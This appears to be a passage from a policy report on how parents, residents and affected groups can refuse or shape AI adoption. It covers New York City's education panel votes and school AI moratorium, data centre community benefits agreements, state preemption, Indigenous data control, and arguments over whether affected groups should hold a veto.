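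A proposal needs 13 yes votes, a majority of all the panel's seats, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In 2022, when the panel had only 15 seats, a contract failed despite a 6–5 vote in favor because three members abstained (Chalkbeat, *NYC's education panel rejects contract*, 2022). All six supporters were appointees of then-mayor Eric Adams.

When every seat is filled, the mayor's 13 appointees can pass a contract that the other 11 members all oppose, but a single abstention among the 13 would block it. Vacancies make blocking easier. Near the end of his term, Adams left three of his seats empty, so nine of the remaining 21 members could block a contract by withholding their votes.

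These numbers understate how much members' independence matters. Since 2022, mayors have been unable to remove members simply for voting against a proposal, according to Chalkbeat's *Mayor Zohran Mamdani names 13 school board members* (2026). Mayors can still decline to reappoint members when their one-year terms end. Gregory Faulkner, who chaired the panel until September 2026, described the change in GovTech's *NYC Schools Advisory Panel Exerts Influence Over School Closures* as a move toward "co-governance". He said the mayor's appointees and the other members used to vote as opposing blocs but now talked to each other.

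### What the panel refused

The panel had long approved most contracts easily. Over the two years to October 2026 it became an obstacle to the department's technology plans, and especially to AI:

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | An AI reading tutor from EPS Learning, for $1.9 million | Officials withdrew it hours before the vote |
| October 2025 | AI contracts with EPS, Lumi and Kiddom | Not approved |
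| April 2026 | A new high school focused on AI | Officials withdrew it before the vote |
| April 2026 | Age of Learning, personalised lessons for children up to second grade | Rejected |
| August 2026 | A $1.65 million extension with the software company Oracle | Failed, with 9 for, 6 against and 2 abstentions |
| September 2026 | The Oracle extension again | Approved, with 16 for, 4 against and 2 abstentions |
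| October 2026 | An extension with PowerSchool for a system that reports absent teachers | Approved |

Officials withdrew the reading tutor proposal in 2024 after Brad Lander, the city's comptroller and financial watchdog, objected, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor* (2024). The proposal returned to the panel in October 2025 and failed to win approval for the third time, by the count in *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night* (Haimson, 2025). Leonie Haimson co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and had urged the panel to vote no. Her account shows that officials can bring a contract back after a refusal, so opponents have to turn up each time.

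Haimson also belonged to a working group appointed by the schools chancellor to help write rules on AI. She told the panel that the group had asked for a list of the AI products in schools, and that an official had refused because of confidentiality agreements with suppliers. Oakland's ordinance would make such agreements unenforceable for surveillance tools. The New York working group could not get the list, but the panel could still vote down the next contract.

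The planned high school, Next Generation, most clearly shows how an upcoming vote can change a decision. Officials wanted it to open in autumn 2026. The application deadline had passed and the school was due to make offers the following week, but the panel still hadn't voted on whether to create it. Faulkner said that while more than 100 parents were attending a meeting about the proposal, the district's leader was out of town promoting the school. Faulkner saw "almost no support" for it on the panel, and the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, took it off the agenda.

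Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who had succeeded Adams in January, denied that the lack of votes was the reason and said that the community needed more time to discuss the plan. Both reasons could have played a part, but Naveed Hasan, who represents Manhattan parents on the panel, said that officials don't usually leave a proposal on the agenda when they know they will lose. The withdrawal disappointed some families, including the mother of a seventh grader, who said that the school would have been a good option for the whole city.

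The panel met for almost seven hours two days after the mayor's remarks, and more than 100 people called for a moratorium on AI in schools, Chalkbeat reported. One was a first grader who said screens weren't good for children's brains. That evening the panel rejected Age of Learning, although three people from the company, including its owner, had come to defend it. Both student members spoke against expanding AI, though neither could vote, according to Haimson's blog post on the meeting, *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (NYC Public School Parents, 2026).

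The department stated in its paperwork that the Age of Learning contract contained no AI products, but it also mentioned an optional feature that used AI to make recommendations from students' assessments. If both statements were accurate, the department meant that AI was not the main product. Parents cared more about whether AI would influence what a four-year-old saw next.

The Oracle contract was the opposite case. Officials said that no AI tools were attached to it. The contract supports a human resources help centre for more than 150,000 employees and a centre that answers about 1,000 calls a day on matters such as enrolment and school buses. Members still had doubts about data privacy and spending on AI, Chalkbeat reported after the August vote. Nine members voted yes and six voted no, which left the contract four votes short of approval. The mayor had chosen most of the panel a month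 earlier.

The refusal lasted about five weeks. *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the panel approved the contract on September 30, after officials warned that losing it would disrupt the help centres. Members who had voted to make a point about AI were now deciding whether callers would get answers to questions such as those about a child's bus. Two of the mayor's appointees abstained.

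The refusals of AI products lasted longer, most likely because the products were new. Schools had been teaching children to read without the EPS tutor, so rejecting it required no change. Rejecting Oracle meant replacing something staff already used. Opponents of AI in schools would therefore do well to focus on first contracts, before a product becomes part of the daily routine.

A panel that can reject purchases also attracts suppliers. Chalkbeat's *NYC education panel holds up $517 million in IT spending* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the panel held up a five-year, $517 million contract for school network equipment after a losing bidder asked for a delay. City officials had warned that this would set a dangerous precedent. Faulkner seemed to regret the vote and said that the panel had "opened the door for others to do the same thing". Suppliers can pay representatives to attend every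 meeting, which many parents can't do.

### The mayor's moratorium

On September 2, 2026, New York City Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use directly, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's public school students, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Students in every grade lose access to companion chatbots. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five supervised pilots, one of which limits students to 15 minutes a week. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, and there are exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English.

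Parents had no vote on this policy, but they had campaigned for it for months. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) credits their organising with forcing the pause. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that in June, 29 of the 51 city council members told the mayor that the schools' AI guidance had not involved parents and teachers enough. The city had already delayed the guidance because of the opposition.

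The panel's refusals probably helped, because a mayor who expects the panel to reject AI contracts gives up less by suspending them. But a new mayor who had promised to listen to parents might have done the same without the panel, and it is impossible to separate the two influences. *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (Klein, 2026) describes the decision as part of a growing national movement to limit AI and screen time in schools.

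The moratorium covered products that had never come up for a panel vote. The mayor said that the city would disable the AI in more than 38 programs it had previously allowed, or drop the programs. At the April meeting Haimson complained that Google's Gemini was prompting children to ask for its help when they logged into their school laptops. A rule about what students may use can stop this, which a vote on new contracts would not have done.

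The department did not publish the list of 38 barred products, and reporters needed more than a month of requests to get it, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). The list included widely used reading and maths curriculums and a chatbot that the department had built itself. Several companies said that their products didn't contain the kind of AI the policy restricts and that they didn't know why they were on the list. A handful had already switched off their AI features and received permission to continue. This suggests that a ban on a feature can work without removing the whole product if the supplier is able and willing to turn the feature off.

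The policy is also easier to undo than a law. It lasts for one school year, during which a Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, teachers, union representatives, elected officials and experts will study the results and recommend what to do next. The city will decide whether to keep the policy, and the parents who won it, the broadest restriction on AI in any American school system, will again have only an advisory role.

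### Having enough votes

The PowerSchool decision in October 2026 showed the limits of giving parents a minority of the seats. PowerSchool, a school software company, suffered a huge theft of student data in 2024, including records from New York. The contract was for reporting absent teachers and did not concern AI. *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again* (Haimson, 2026) reports that all five members elected through the parent councils voted against it, as did the Brooklyn borough president's appointee. All 13 of the mayor's appointees and two others voted in favour.

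In that vote, the five parent representatives opposed the purchase and lost to a majority that other people had chosen. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission lost in the same way, though it had only an advisory vote and the parents had formal ones. The earlier refusals on AI happened because members from several blocs agreed with the parents.

One way to give the five a binding say would be a double majority, under which a contract needs 13 votes overall, including at least three of theirs. This rule would have stopped the PowerSchool extension. It would also let three people, elected by parent council presidents rather than directly by parents, block a contract for a system of nearly a million students. If the city adopted such a rule, it would make sense to limit it to technology that handles students' data or makes decisions about them, so that three members couldn't hold up bus or food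 contracts.

Chicago is trying a different arrangement, in which voters elect the whole school board for the first time. Koumpilova (2026) reports in *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* that before the November 2026 election, the group Illinois Families for Public Schools asked candidates to pledge to push for a three-year ban on AI. Some agreed. An elected board doesn't depend on a mayor's appointees, but members who signed the pledge would still need a majority to pass a ban.

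The proposed ban covers teachers as well as students. Parents might see it as a way to protect children, while a teacher who uses AI to prepare lessons might see it as a decision about teachers' working conditions. Teachers can raise that through their union, so a board that voted for the ban might end up negotiating with them over how to apply it.

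## Can communities secure enforceable terms by contract?

When a council or school board votes on a purchase, the people affected depend on how others vote. A community benefits agreement can make them, or their city, a party to a contract with the developer. They support a project, or at least don't fight it, in return for promises of money, jobs or limits on noise and pollution. Whoever signed the agreement can sue over a breach. Most such bargaining over AI now concerns data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems.

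### How an agreement works

The developer mainly gains time. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) explains that the community might write to permitting authorities in support of the project, or agree not to start or continue a lawsuit. A developer with expensive equipment on order may find it cheaper to pay for a park than to spend another year in hearings. But the community gives up much of its leverage when it signs, while the developer may have 20 years to deliver. The community therefore needs precise promises and a way to enforce them.

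World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress*, a guide from an environmental research organisation, distinguishes private agreements from public ones:

| | Private agreement | Public agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs for the community | A coalition of residents, unions and local groups | The city or county |
| What the developer gains | Support, or no lawsuit or campaign | Rezoning, tax relief or a utility connection |
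| Who can sue over a breach | The groups that signed | The city or county |
| Main weakness | The groups may lack money, and may not speak for their neighbours | Officials may negotiate in secret or fail to enforce the terms |

Residents who didn't sign the contract usually can't sue to enforce it, unless it gives them that right. The institute recommends fixed daily fines, a neutral monitor and a fund, paid for by the developer, that the community can use to hire its own lawyers and engineers. It also wants the parent company to sign. Developers sometimes create a separate company for each data centre, and if only that company signs, it may have no money left when the community tries to collect a fine.

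### Who speaks for the neighbourhood

Community benefits agreements come from urban property development. In the best-known early example, from 2001, a coalition of more than 30 groups agreed not to oppose an entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles. The developer needed subsidies and approvals from the city. In return for the coalition's support, it promised affordable homes, $1 million for parks, and a goal of paying living wages in 70 percent of the jobs.

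The agreement for Atlantic Yards, a basketball arena and housing project in Brooklyn, turned out worse. Eight groups signed it in 2005. At least one of them had taken money from the developer, and many of the project's most active opponents stayed out. The agreement called for an independent monitor, but the developer never hired one. Contract law doesn't require the groups that sign to show that they represent anyone, so a developer can look for the friendliest ones. The World Resources Institute writes that many past agreements failed because they had vague wording, no independent monitoring or weak enforcement.

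A Detroit ordinance that voters approved in 2016 requires a developer to negotiate with a Neighborhood Advisory Council if its project costs at least $75 million and receives at least $1 million in city land or tax relief. Residents elect two of the council's nine members. The city's planning director chooses four, and members of the city council choose the other three. The city council then votes on the terms and can approve the project even if the neighbourhood's representatives object. On the same ballot, voters rejected a rival proposal that would have required developers to sign binding agreements with residents' groups.

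The World Resources Institute praises Detroit's model because it replaces organising project by project with a clear framework, which helps neighbourhoods that have no strong coalition. But the developer makes its binding commitments to the city and only has to negotiate with the residents' council. The city, which wanted the project, also tracks and reports on whether the developer keeps those commitments.

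### Lancaster signs

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has the best-known agreement on AI data centres. Chirisa Technology Parks and its partners plan to build data centres on two sites in the city. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, plans to lease the first and has pledged to invest $6 billion in it.

The city negotiated from a weak position. In February 2025 its zoning officer classed data centres as "wholesale trade and storage", a use already allowed on both sites (Reber, 2025, *Lancaster city data centers face zoning hearing, possible new regulations*). A resident, Frank Arcoleo, appealed, and in August the city council voted to draft stricter zoning rules. It was uncertain whether the rules would come in time, and the first phase needed no land development approval because it stayed within the footprint of an existing building. The developers risked delay, but the city could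 have ended up with the data centres and no conditions on them.

They signed an agreement in late 2025. The main promises below come from the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. The weaknesses come from Columbia Law School and from the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, which compares ten agreements between local governments and data centre developers.

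| Subject | Promise | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | No louder than the existing background noise at nearby homes and parks | No decibel figure, and the city can complain only once every two years |
| Water | At most 20,000 gallons a day for each campus, when the previous user took at least 100,000 | No efficiency standard for the cooling system, which uses a lot of electricity |
| Energy | Only clean electricity | The developers can buy renewable energy credits instead, and the penalty for failing comes out of a $10 million guarantee |
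| Money | $20 million for two local funds | The developers pay in stages as they finance and open each building |
| Jobs | A plan with percentage goals for local hiring | The developers only have to make "good faith efforts" |

The wording of the noise clause matters. If it limits only the sound a campus adds, a campus next to homes with a background level of 50 decibels could produce 50 decibels of its own. Two equal sources together are about 3 decibels louder than one, so residents would hear about 53 decibels even though the developer had kept its promise.

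Enforcement is stronger. After giving the developers 30 to 60 days to correct a breach, the city can ask a court to order them to comply or even to stop operating. If they miss a payment, the city can draw on a bank guarantee. Anyone who buys the property takes on the same obligations. But these powers belong to the city, so a resident who can't sleep has to persuade officials to use them.

The campaign group Lancaster Stands Up said it received the text only two days before the council voted. Three business and development organisations and the Spanish American Civic Association signed a letter to the council supporting the agreement (Lancaster Chamber, 2025). One signatory, the county's economic development company, will help plan how to spend $10 million of the money. According to Columbia, the committee that decides on that spending has no direct community representative. Keystone Newsroom's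 *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers* (2025) reports that Arcoleo, who had appealed against the zoning decision, described the agreement as essentially an attempt to limit the harm.

Lancaster did at least publish its agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes how researchers had to request some of the others under public records laws. Officials often negotiate under confidentiality agreements. The World Resources Institute reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with data centres have signed them. In DeKalb, Illinois, the contract lets the company review public records requests and redact documents before the city releases them.

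### Tucson refuses

Beale Infrastructure planned a data centre campus called Project Blue on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. Pima County agreed in June 2025 to sell Beale the land on condition that Tucson annexed the site, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page. Beale wanted annexation because it would give the campus access to city water. In a draft agreement, the company offered to save or find more water than the campus would use.

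In August the city council unanimously refused to annex the land, but AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) noted that the developer could still build outside the city limits. Beale took that route and waived the annexation condition, and by December the sale was nearly final, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). A county supervisor said that only criminal or fraudulent conduct would justify stopping the sale. Lee Ziesche, of the No Desert Data Center Coalition, argued that the county could still refuse to close and that the likely lawsuit would be worth fighting. The developer now plans to complete the project in 2028, according to Kunichoff's *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (2026).

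The refusal probably changed how the campus will use water. Beale's agreement with the county requires air cooling and allows water only for domestic purposes. In other respects that agreement is weaker than Lancaster's. The developer decides whether to make its financial contributions, and disputes over renewable energy go to nonbinding mediation. The county also can't ask a court to order the developer to keep its promises. It could seek damages for some breaches, but the loss from a broken environmental promise may be hard to price.

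Tucson could veto annexation and city water for the data centre, but not the project itself. People who wanted to protect the water supply got much of what they wanted, but those who opposed the data centre altogether got at most a delay.

### Monterey Park votes

Voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, passed a permanent ban on data centres in June 2026 with 86 percent of the vote. The investment firm HMC StratCap had already withdrawn its proposal in March, according to *In a first for the country, voters in Monterey Park ban data centers* (2026), and the measure had no formal opposition. The public campaign may have been enough to make the firm leave, but the vote also stops a later city council from letting another developer in. A trade group, the Data Center Coalition, objected that the ban would cost residents jobs and investment.

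Voters in other places made similar choices on November 3, 2026. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local ballot measures, 40 of which went against data centres. Nine of the 40 were non-binding. The results come from places where the issue was contentious enough to reach a ballot, so they are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

Some of these votes dealt with the terms of a project. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected an outline meant to guide the village's negotiations with the data centre company EdgeConneX. Few affected groups get to vote before there is a final contract. Voters in Grove City, also in Ohio, gave themselves a vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power, or 500,000 gallons of water a day. They also adopted enforceable standards for the effects of such developments on the community.

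### What residents can withhold

A community can bargain only if it controls something the developer needs:

| What the developer needs | How residents have used it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning permission | The Minneapolis council voted in November 2026 to require its approval for every new data centre | Existing rules may already allow the project, as in Lancaster |
| Tax relief | Port Washington, Wisconsin, now needs voters' approval for incentives above $10 million | The developer may build without the incentive |
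| Water | Tucson refused annexation | The developer may change its cooling system |
| Electricity | Residents can object, but seldom decide | Arizona's utility regulator approved the supply for Project Blue |

The Minneapolis rule was the second choice of campaigners who wanted a ban (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations*, 2026). Residents of Port Washington were reacting to a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, according to the Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide* (2026). But their referendum restricts future projects, so it came too late to affect that campus (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026). Business groups then challenged the measure in court (*Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S.*).

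Tax relief can cost a community far more than it receives. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, developers will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of their project, while the city will return an estimated $529 million of their property taxes over 20 years, about 29 times as much. Defenders can reply that the project might have gone elsewhere without the rebate, and that the city could still keep roughly $470 million if tax receipts reach the projected maximum of $1 billion. But if the developers would have come anyway, the city gave up the rebated taxes in exchange for the much smaller fund. The Federation of American Scientists recommends against granting such incentives unless the government can reopen negotiations after five years.

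St. Louis offered a data centre developer no tax relief and got a partial guarantee of local tax revenue. If the data centre brings in less local tax than the agreement projects, the developer must pay $15,000 for every $100,000 of the shortfall. This is easy to enforce because the city doesn't have to prove harm.

An agreement also binds the community. Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, wanted a referendum on a 2,614-acre zone for data centres, but the state's highest court blocked it. The county then negotiated an agreement that provides more than $110 million for schools, parks and other local projects. It also limits noise at the boundary to 55 decibels, instead of the 70 the zoning would have allowed. In exchange, the county freezes its zoning laws during construction. If a later council restricts the project, the county breaches the contract and the developer can seek damages.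 In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every council member who had approved a $6 billion data centre, but a city's contracts normally remain in force after an election.

### States that remove local control

Most American cities and counties have only the powers their state gives them, so a state can take away their leverage. West Virginia has barred local regulation of data centres, citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Legislators there rejected efforts to restore local control, according to an article headline listed in the Local Solutions Support Center's *West Virginians asked for more local control over data centers* (2026).

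Pennsylvania's Senate Bill 939 would stop local governments from imposing certain zoning limits on data centres of 50 megawatts or more, according to the Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Uniformity vs. Authority*. Lancaster's developers negotiated while the council was drafting stricter zoning rules. If the bill passes, the next city in Lancaster's position may have much less leverage over developers.

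Other states restrict the agreements themselves. Tennessee bars local governments from requiring one as a condition of state incentives or tax breaks, and Texas bars them from requiring one at all. Developers can still agree to one voluntarily. El Paso, Texas, has a contract that offers a developer rebates on city taxes if it keeps $800 million invested and creates 50 jobs. Under such laws, a city can get promises more easily by offering tax relief than by making them a condition of permission to build.

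States can also side with the objectors. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centre permits. In Congress, Rep. Barrett's discussion draft of the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026) would stop federal agencies from overriding state or local decisions about where to build data centres on non-federal land, but it would not protect a city from its own state. Supporters of preemption argue that if every town can refuse, the country may not get the computing power it needs. This is a serious argument, but it would be easier to accept if the states that removed local vetoes also gave residents a share of the benefits.

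### Indigenous consent

Indigenous peoples base their claim to consent on their rights to land and self-government, so they don't need a developer to offer them a deal first. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) sets the standard of free, prior and informed consent. This means that a community decides without pressure, before the government approves a project, and with a full account of its effects. For projects on Indigenous land, article 32 requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. The declaration isn't a treaty, so what a community can enforce depends mostly on national law:

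| Rule | What the community can enforce |
|---|---|
| UN declaration | Little, unless national law gives it effect |
| Canada's duty to consult | A court can cancel an approval if the government did not consult properly, but the Supreme Court held in *Haida Nation* (2004) that the duty does not create a veto |
| Philippines, Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act (1997) | Government agencies may not license a project on ancestral land without certified consent |
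| Australia's Northern Territory, Land Rights Act (1976) | Traditional owners can refuse mineral exploration, normally for at least five years, but the federal government can override them in the national interest |

The two strongest rules can bind a government as well as a company, but neither settles who speaks for the community. In the Philippines, campaigners have accused mining companies of getting consent from leaders whom their communities did not recognise. Critics similarly questioned the signatories in Brooklyn.

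In January 2025 the chief of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta, Canada, objected that the province had not consulted his people about Wonder Valley, a huge data centre park planned on their traditional territory. Under Canadian law the nation could ask a court to order proper consultation, but a court would be less likely to uphold a permanent refusal.

Data can also come under Indigenous control. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran a campaign in 2018 in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of spoken Māori in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition software. Large technology companies wanted such data, but Te Hiku decided not to release the recordings freely. It wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which it looks after the recordings for the people who made them. Licensees must respect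 Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to, and pass the benefits back to Māori.

Te Hiku can refuse access to anyone who won't accept these terms, and it could sue a licensee that broke them. But the licence doesn't bind companies that get Māori speech elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on data that included more than 1,000 hours of audio labelled as Māori, and Te Hiku's staff objected publicly. The licence works because Te Hiku keeps the recordings itself, so a community whose speech is already online would gain much less from a similar licence.

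### Limits on the AI itself

The Federation of American Scientists sorted the terms of the ten data centre agreements into 15 topics. Nine deal with taxes, eight with financial contributions, six with water and five with noise. None of the topics covers what the computers may be used for. Lancaster's agreement regulates lighting and how the owners dispose of old equipment, but nothing in the city's description of it would stop CoreWeave's customers from using the buildings to train a chatbot or to score welfare applicants.

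This is partly because the developer signs as a landlord. CoreWeave will be its tenant, and the companies that run AI models will be CoreWeave's customers. A limit on use would have to be included in each of these contracts, and it would be hard to monitor because customers' work is confidential and changes all the time.

American law also limits the conditions a government can attach to a building permit. The Supreme Court held in *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994) that these conditions must be related to the project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. Limits on a data centre's noise and water use clearly qualify. A ban on using it to run software that ranks job applicants in other states probably wouldn't, although a developer could accept one voluntarily. The ban might not achieve much, since a company can move its computing to another data centre.

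The neighbours of a data centre are also a different group from the people its AI systems affect. Lancaster's residents have a strong claim to decide how much noise they live with, but no better claim than anyone else to decide how a hospital in Ohio uses AI. That hospital's patients have no say in Lancaster. Refusing a building can slow the companies that want to use it, but it gives neither group control over those companies' models.

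Campaigners have also won enforceable limits on the use of an AI system through a lawsuit. Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service, which it sold to police forces and others. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union sued it together with groups that included advocates for survivors of sexual violence, for sex workers and for Latina women. They relied on an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints and lets individuals sue. In the 2022 settlement Clearview agreed not to give most private companies in the United States access to its database and, for five years, not to sell access to state or local police in Illinois.

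Like neighbours who can hold up a developer's permit, the groups had bargaining power, but theirs came from a right over the data the system used. Hardly any other American state lets people sue over their faceprints this way. The settlement also came after hundreds of police forces had tried the software, and the Illinois police ban runs out in 2027.

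## Should affected groups be able to say no?

Very few affected groups have held a veto over an AI system, so the case for giving them one rests mostly on argument. The case is strongest when people can't avoid the system, as with welfare claimants, and the buyer bears none of the harm. For most other purchases, a refusal that somebody else can override, but only openly and with some consequences for doing so, would answer the main objections and still give the group more power than consultation does.

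### The all-affected principle

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Roman private law contained a similar maxim. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it probably the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include. Dahl also saw that it could extend the vote to people in other countries. A Latin American friend had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

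The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that everyone a decision might possibly affect should have a vote on it. The vote can't be limited to the people the decision actually affects, because who they are depends on what the voters decide. For example, if a hospital buys triage software, it affects the patients whom the software ranks too low, but if it rejects the software, it affects those who would have seen a doctor sooner.

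Critics reply that a principle this broad can't settle whom to include, which was its original purpose. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* reaches this conclusion because it accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a simpler objection. If several people want to marry the same person, that person's choice affects them all, but none of them should get a vote on it.

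Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, answers both objections by counting only interests in self-determination and self-development, and by giving people a stronger claim the more a decision affects those interests. Nozick's suitors then have no claim, because choosing a spouse is central to the chooser's self-determination. If an AI system scores benefit applications, an applicant whose rent depends on the score would have a strong claim, a taxpayer who dislikes the idea of scoring would have a weak one, and a supplier hoping for the sale would have almost none.

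Even this narrower principle supports giving people a say, but not necessarily a veto. *The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung, 2013) extends the principle to companies and public agencies but allows influence to be indirect or delegated. Fung and Gray even count a rule requiring decision-makers to review the effects on people as a weak form of influence. On that view, Canada's algorithmic impact assessments go some way towards satisfying the principle, although claimants can't block a system. Supporters of a veto therefore have to show why weaker kinds of influence aren't enough.

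Supporters of a veto also have to explain why banning the harm wouldn't be enough. *Defining the demos* argues that limiting what a group may do to others is better than changing who belongs to the group. A Dutch court ended the SyRI fraud detection system by applying such a limit, without giving anyone a new vote. A veto adds little where the law already forbids a harm and people can prove it. It matters more where the harm is lawful or hard to prove in advance, as when a child welfare tool treats poverty as a sign of danger.

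### Power and knowledge

The main argument for letting affected groups refuse a system, and not just consulting them, is that consultation doesn't change the balance of power. Countervailing power is a weaker side's ability to push back against a stronger one, as a union does against an employer. Fung and Wright argue in *Countervailing Power in Empowered Participatory Governance* that fair participation depends on the social forces around an institution as well as on its design.

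The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe applies a similar idea to algorithms in government. In *To Democratize Algorithms*, Okidegbe argues that the problem is power, not just missing public input, and that public deliberation can make things worse by building trust in systems that entrench inequality. Kaminski and Malgieri note that Okidegbe wants communities to be able to veto algorithms in the criminal justice system.

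A veto can change a purchase even if nobody uses it, because a buyer who expects a refusal has reason to negotiate early. But the law can't supply all the power a group needs. OnLabor's *Law and Organizing for Countervailing Power* argues that the law should help tenants, debtors and welfare recipients organise, as it does workers. Without an organisation, a group with a veto may not learn about a purchase until it is too late to refuse.

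Affected people also know things that buyers don't. DeVrio and colleagues (2024) describe hotel guests who found that Booking.com's review system never produced a score below 2.5, however low they rated a hotel. They also describe how students protested against A-level grades set by an algorithm, and the authorities then replaced those grades with teachers' grades.

But in both cases people found the fault by using the system or receiving its results, which supports a right to refuse renewal more than a right to refuse the first purchase. Before a purchase, affected people mostly know about the present service and its data. That knowledge can still be valuable. Amsterdam's Participation Council warned about discrimination in Smart Check before the city had tested it.

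Some supporters say a veto would be worth having even if it improved nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that decision-makers owe it to the people they affect to treat them as equals. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the rules didn't make people think the division was fairer, but letting them discuss and change it did, even though 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have discovered that there was no better division. The 80 percent figure could reassure a buyer that people given a say will often leave a decision unchanged, but sharing goods in a small group is much easier than agreeing on a surveillance contract.

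### Elected bodies and the employers' case

For public purchases, opponents can say that voters already have a veto through the people they elect. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, use up resources in ways that lead to injustice and create its own moral blind spots. Himmelreich would make government agencies more democratic instead.

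Washington State's cities and counties made this case as employers in 2025, when they opposed the state's bill on bargaining over AI. According to the Washington House of Representatives' summary of their testimony, they argued that managers must be able to choose technology without bargaining over it. They also warned that regular software updates now often include AI, so a required update could set off negotiations, and that bargaining could stop a technology that saves money. The state's ports took no formal side but said that delay might make them lose gains in safety and efficiency.

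The point about updates is good, though an amendment later exempted them. The point about savings is weaker because it ignores that a system may save the employer money by making its staff worse off, which is the main reason a union would object. Opponents also told the *Washington State Standard* (2025) that the bill would tilt the balance of power too far towards workers. That was partly a disagreement about how much power workers should have, and a study of delays could not settle it.

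Elections are a poor way for a small group to object to one purchase. Warren points out that voters choose between whole programmes, and that some issues hardly ever reach the ballot. Benefit claimants are also a minority in most cities. A council or legislature can give claimants a veto and keep the power to override it, which would make the veto part of representative government. The objection that a veto competes with representative government hardly applies to private employers, because staff don't elect the managers who buy software.

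### When a small group holds out

A group with a veto might use it to get something unrelated to the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is worth 500,000 to a city and would do 100,000 of harm to the group. Concessions worth anything between those amounts would leave both sides better off than if the city didn't buy the system. A modest group might ask for 120,000 and a tougher one for 450,000. Either way the system would go ahead, but the tougher group would take most of the gain that other residents would otherwise get.

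The risk grows with the number of vetoes. If three groups each demanded 200,000, the total would be 600,000 and the city would abandon the deal, even if the combined harm was only 300,000.

It is often hard to tell whether a group is holding out for too much or asking for fair compensation. American dockworkers won job guarantees in return for accepting some automated equipment. Whether they asked too much depends on how much of the savings from automation one thinks they deserve. A rule could exclude the clearest abuses by requiring groups to base a refusal on the system's effects, just as American law requires conditions on building permits to relate to the project's effects. Putting everyone affected in one body, instead of giving several groups a veto each, would also help.

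### Who speaks, and for whom?

The people who take part may not be typical of the people affected. Fox (2020) reports in *Contested Terrain* that, in research on international development, some critics argue that elites always capture official participation, while others think there are exceptions. Warren notes that well-organised groups and lobbyists often dominate when people volunteer to take part.

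Random selection is the usual remedy. A public body draws names from the affected population, adjusts the draw so that the panel resembles it, and pays members for their time. Okidegbe has proposed something close to jury selection for criminal justice algorithms. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury of Brussels residents that considered using AI to distribute electricity during brownouts. A sample of residents suits that question because a power shortage could affect anyone in the city. For a welfare algorithm, the names would have to come from a list of claimants.

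A random panel is more representative than a campaign group but usually weaker. Its members have no organisation to support them, tend to depend on the buyer for information, and disband when the work is done. One solution is to let the panel vote and let unions and claimants' groups present evidence to it. Those groups would keep the right to sue if the buyer ignores the result.

### When affected groups disagree

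A veto also favours people who want things to stay as they are. In Oakland, giving a veto to residents who feared the licence-plate cameras would have let them block the system, but residents who wanted it for safety could not have required it. The status quo can be unfair too, for instance if caseworkers are more biased than the software that would advise them.

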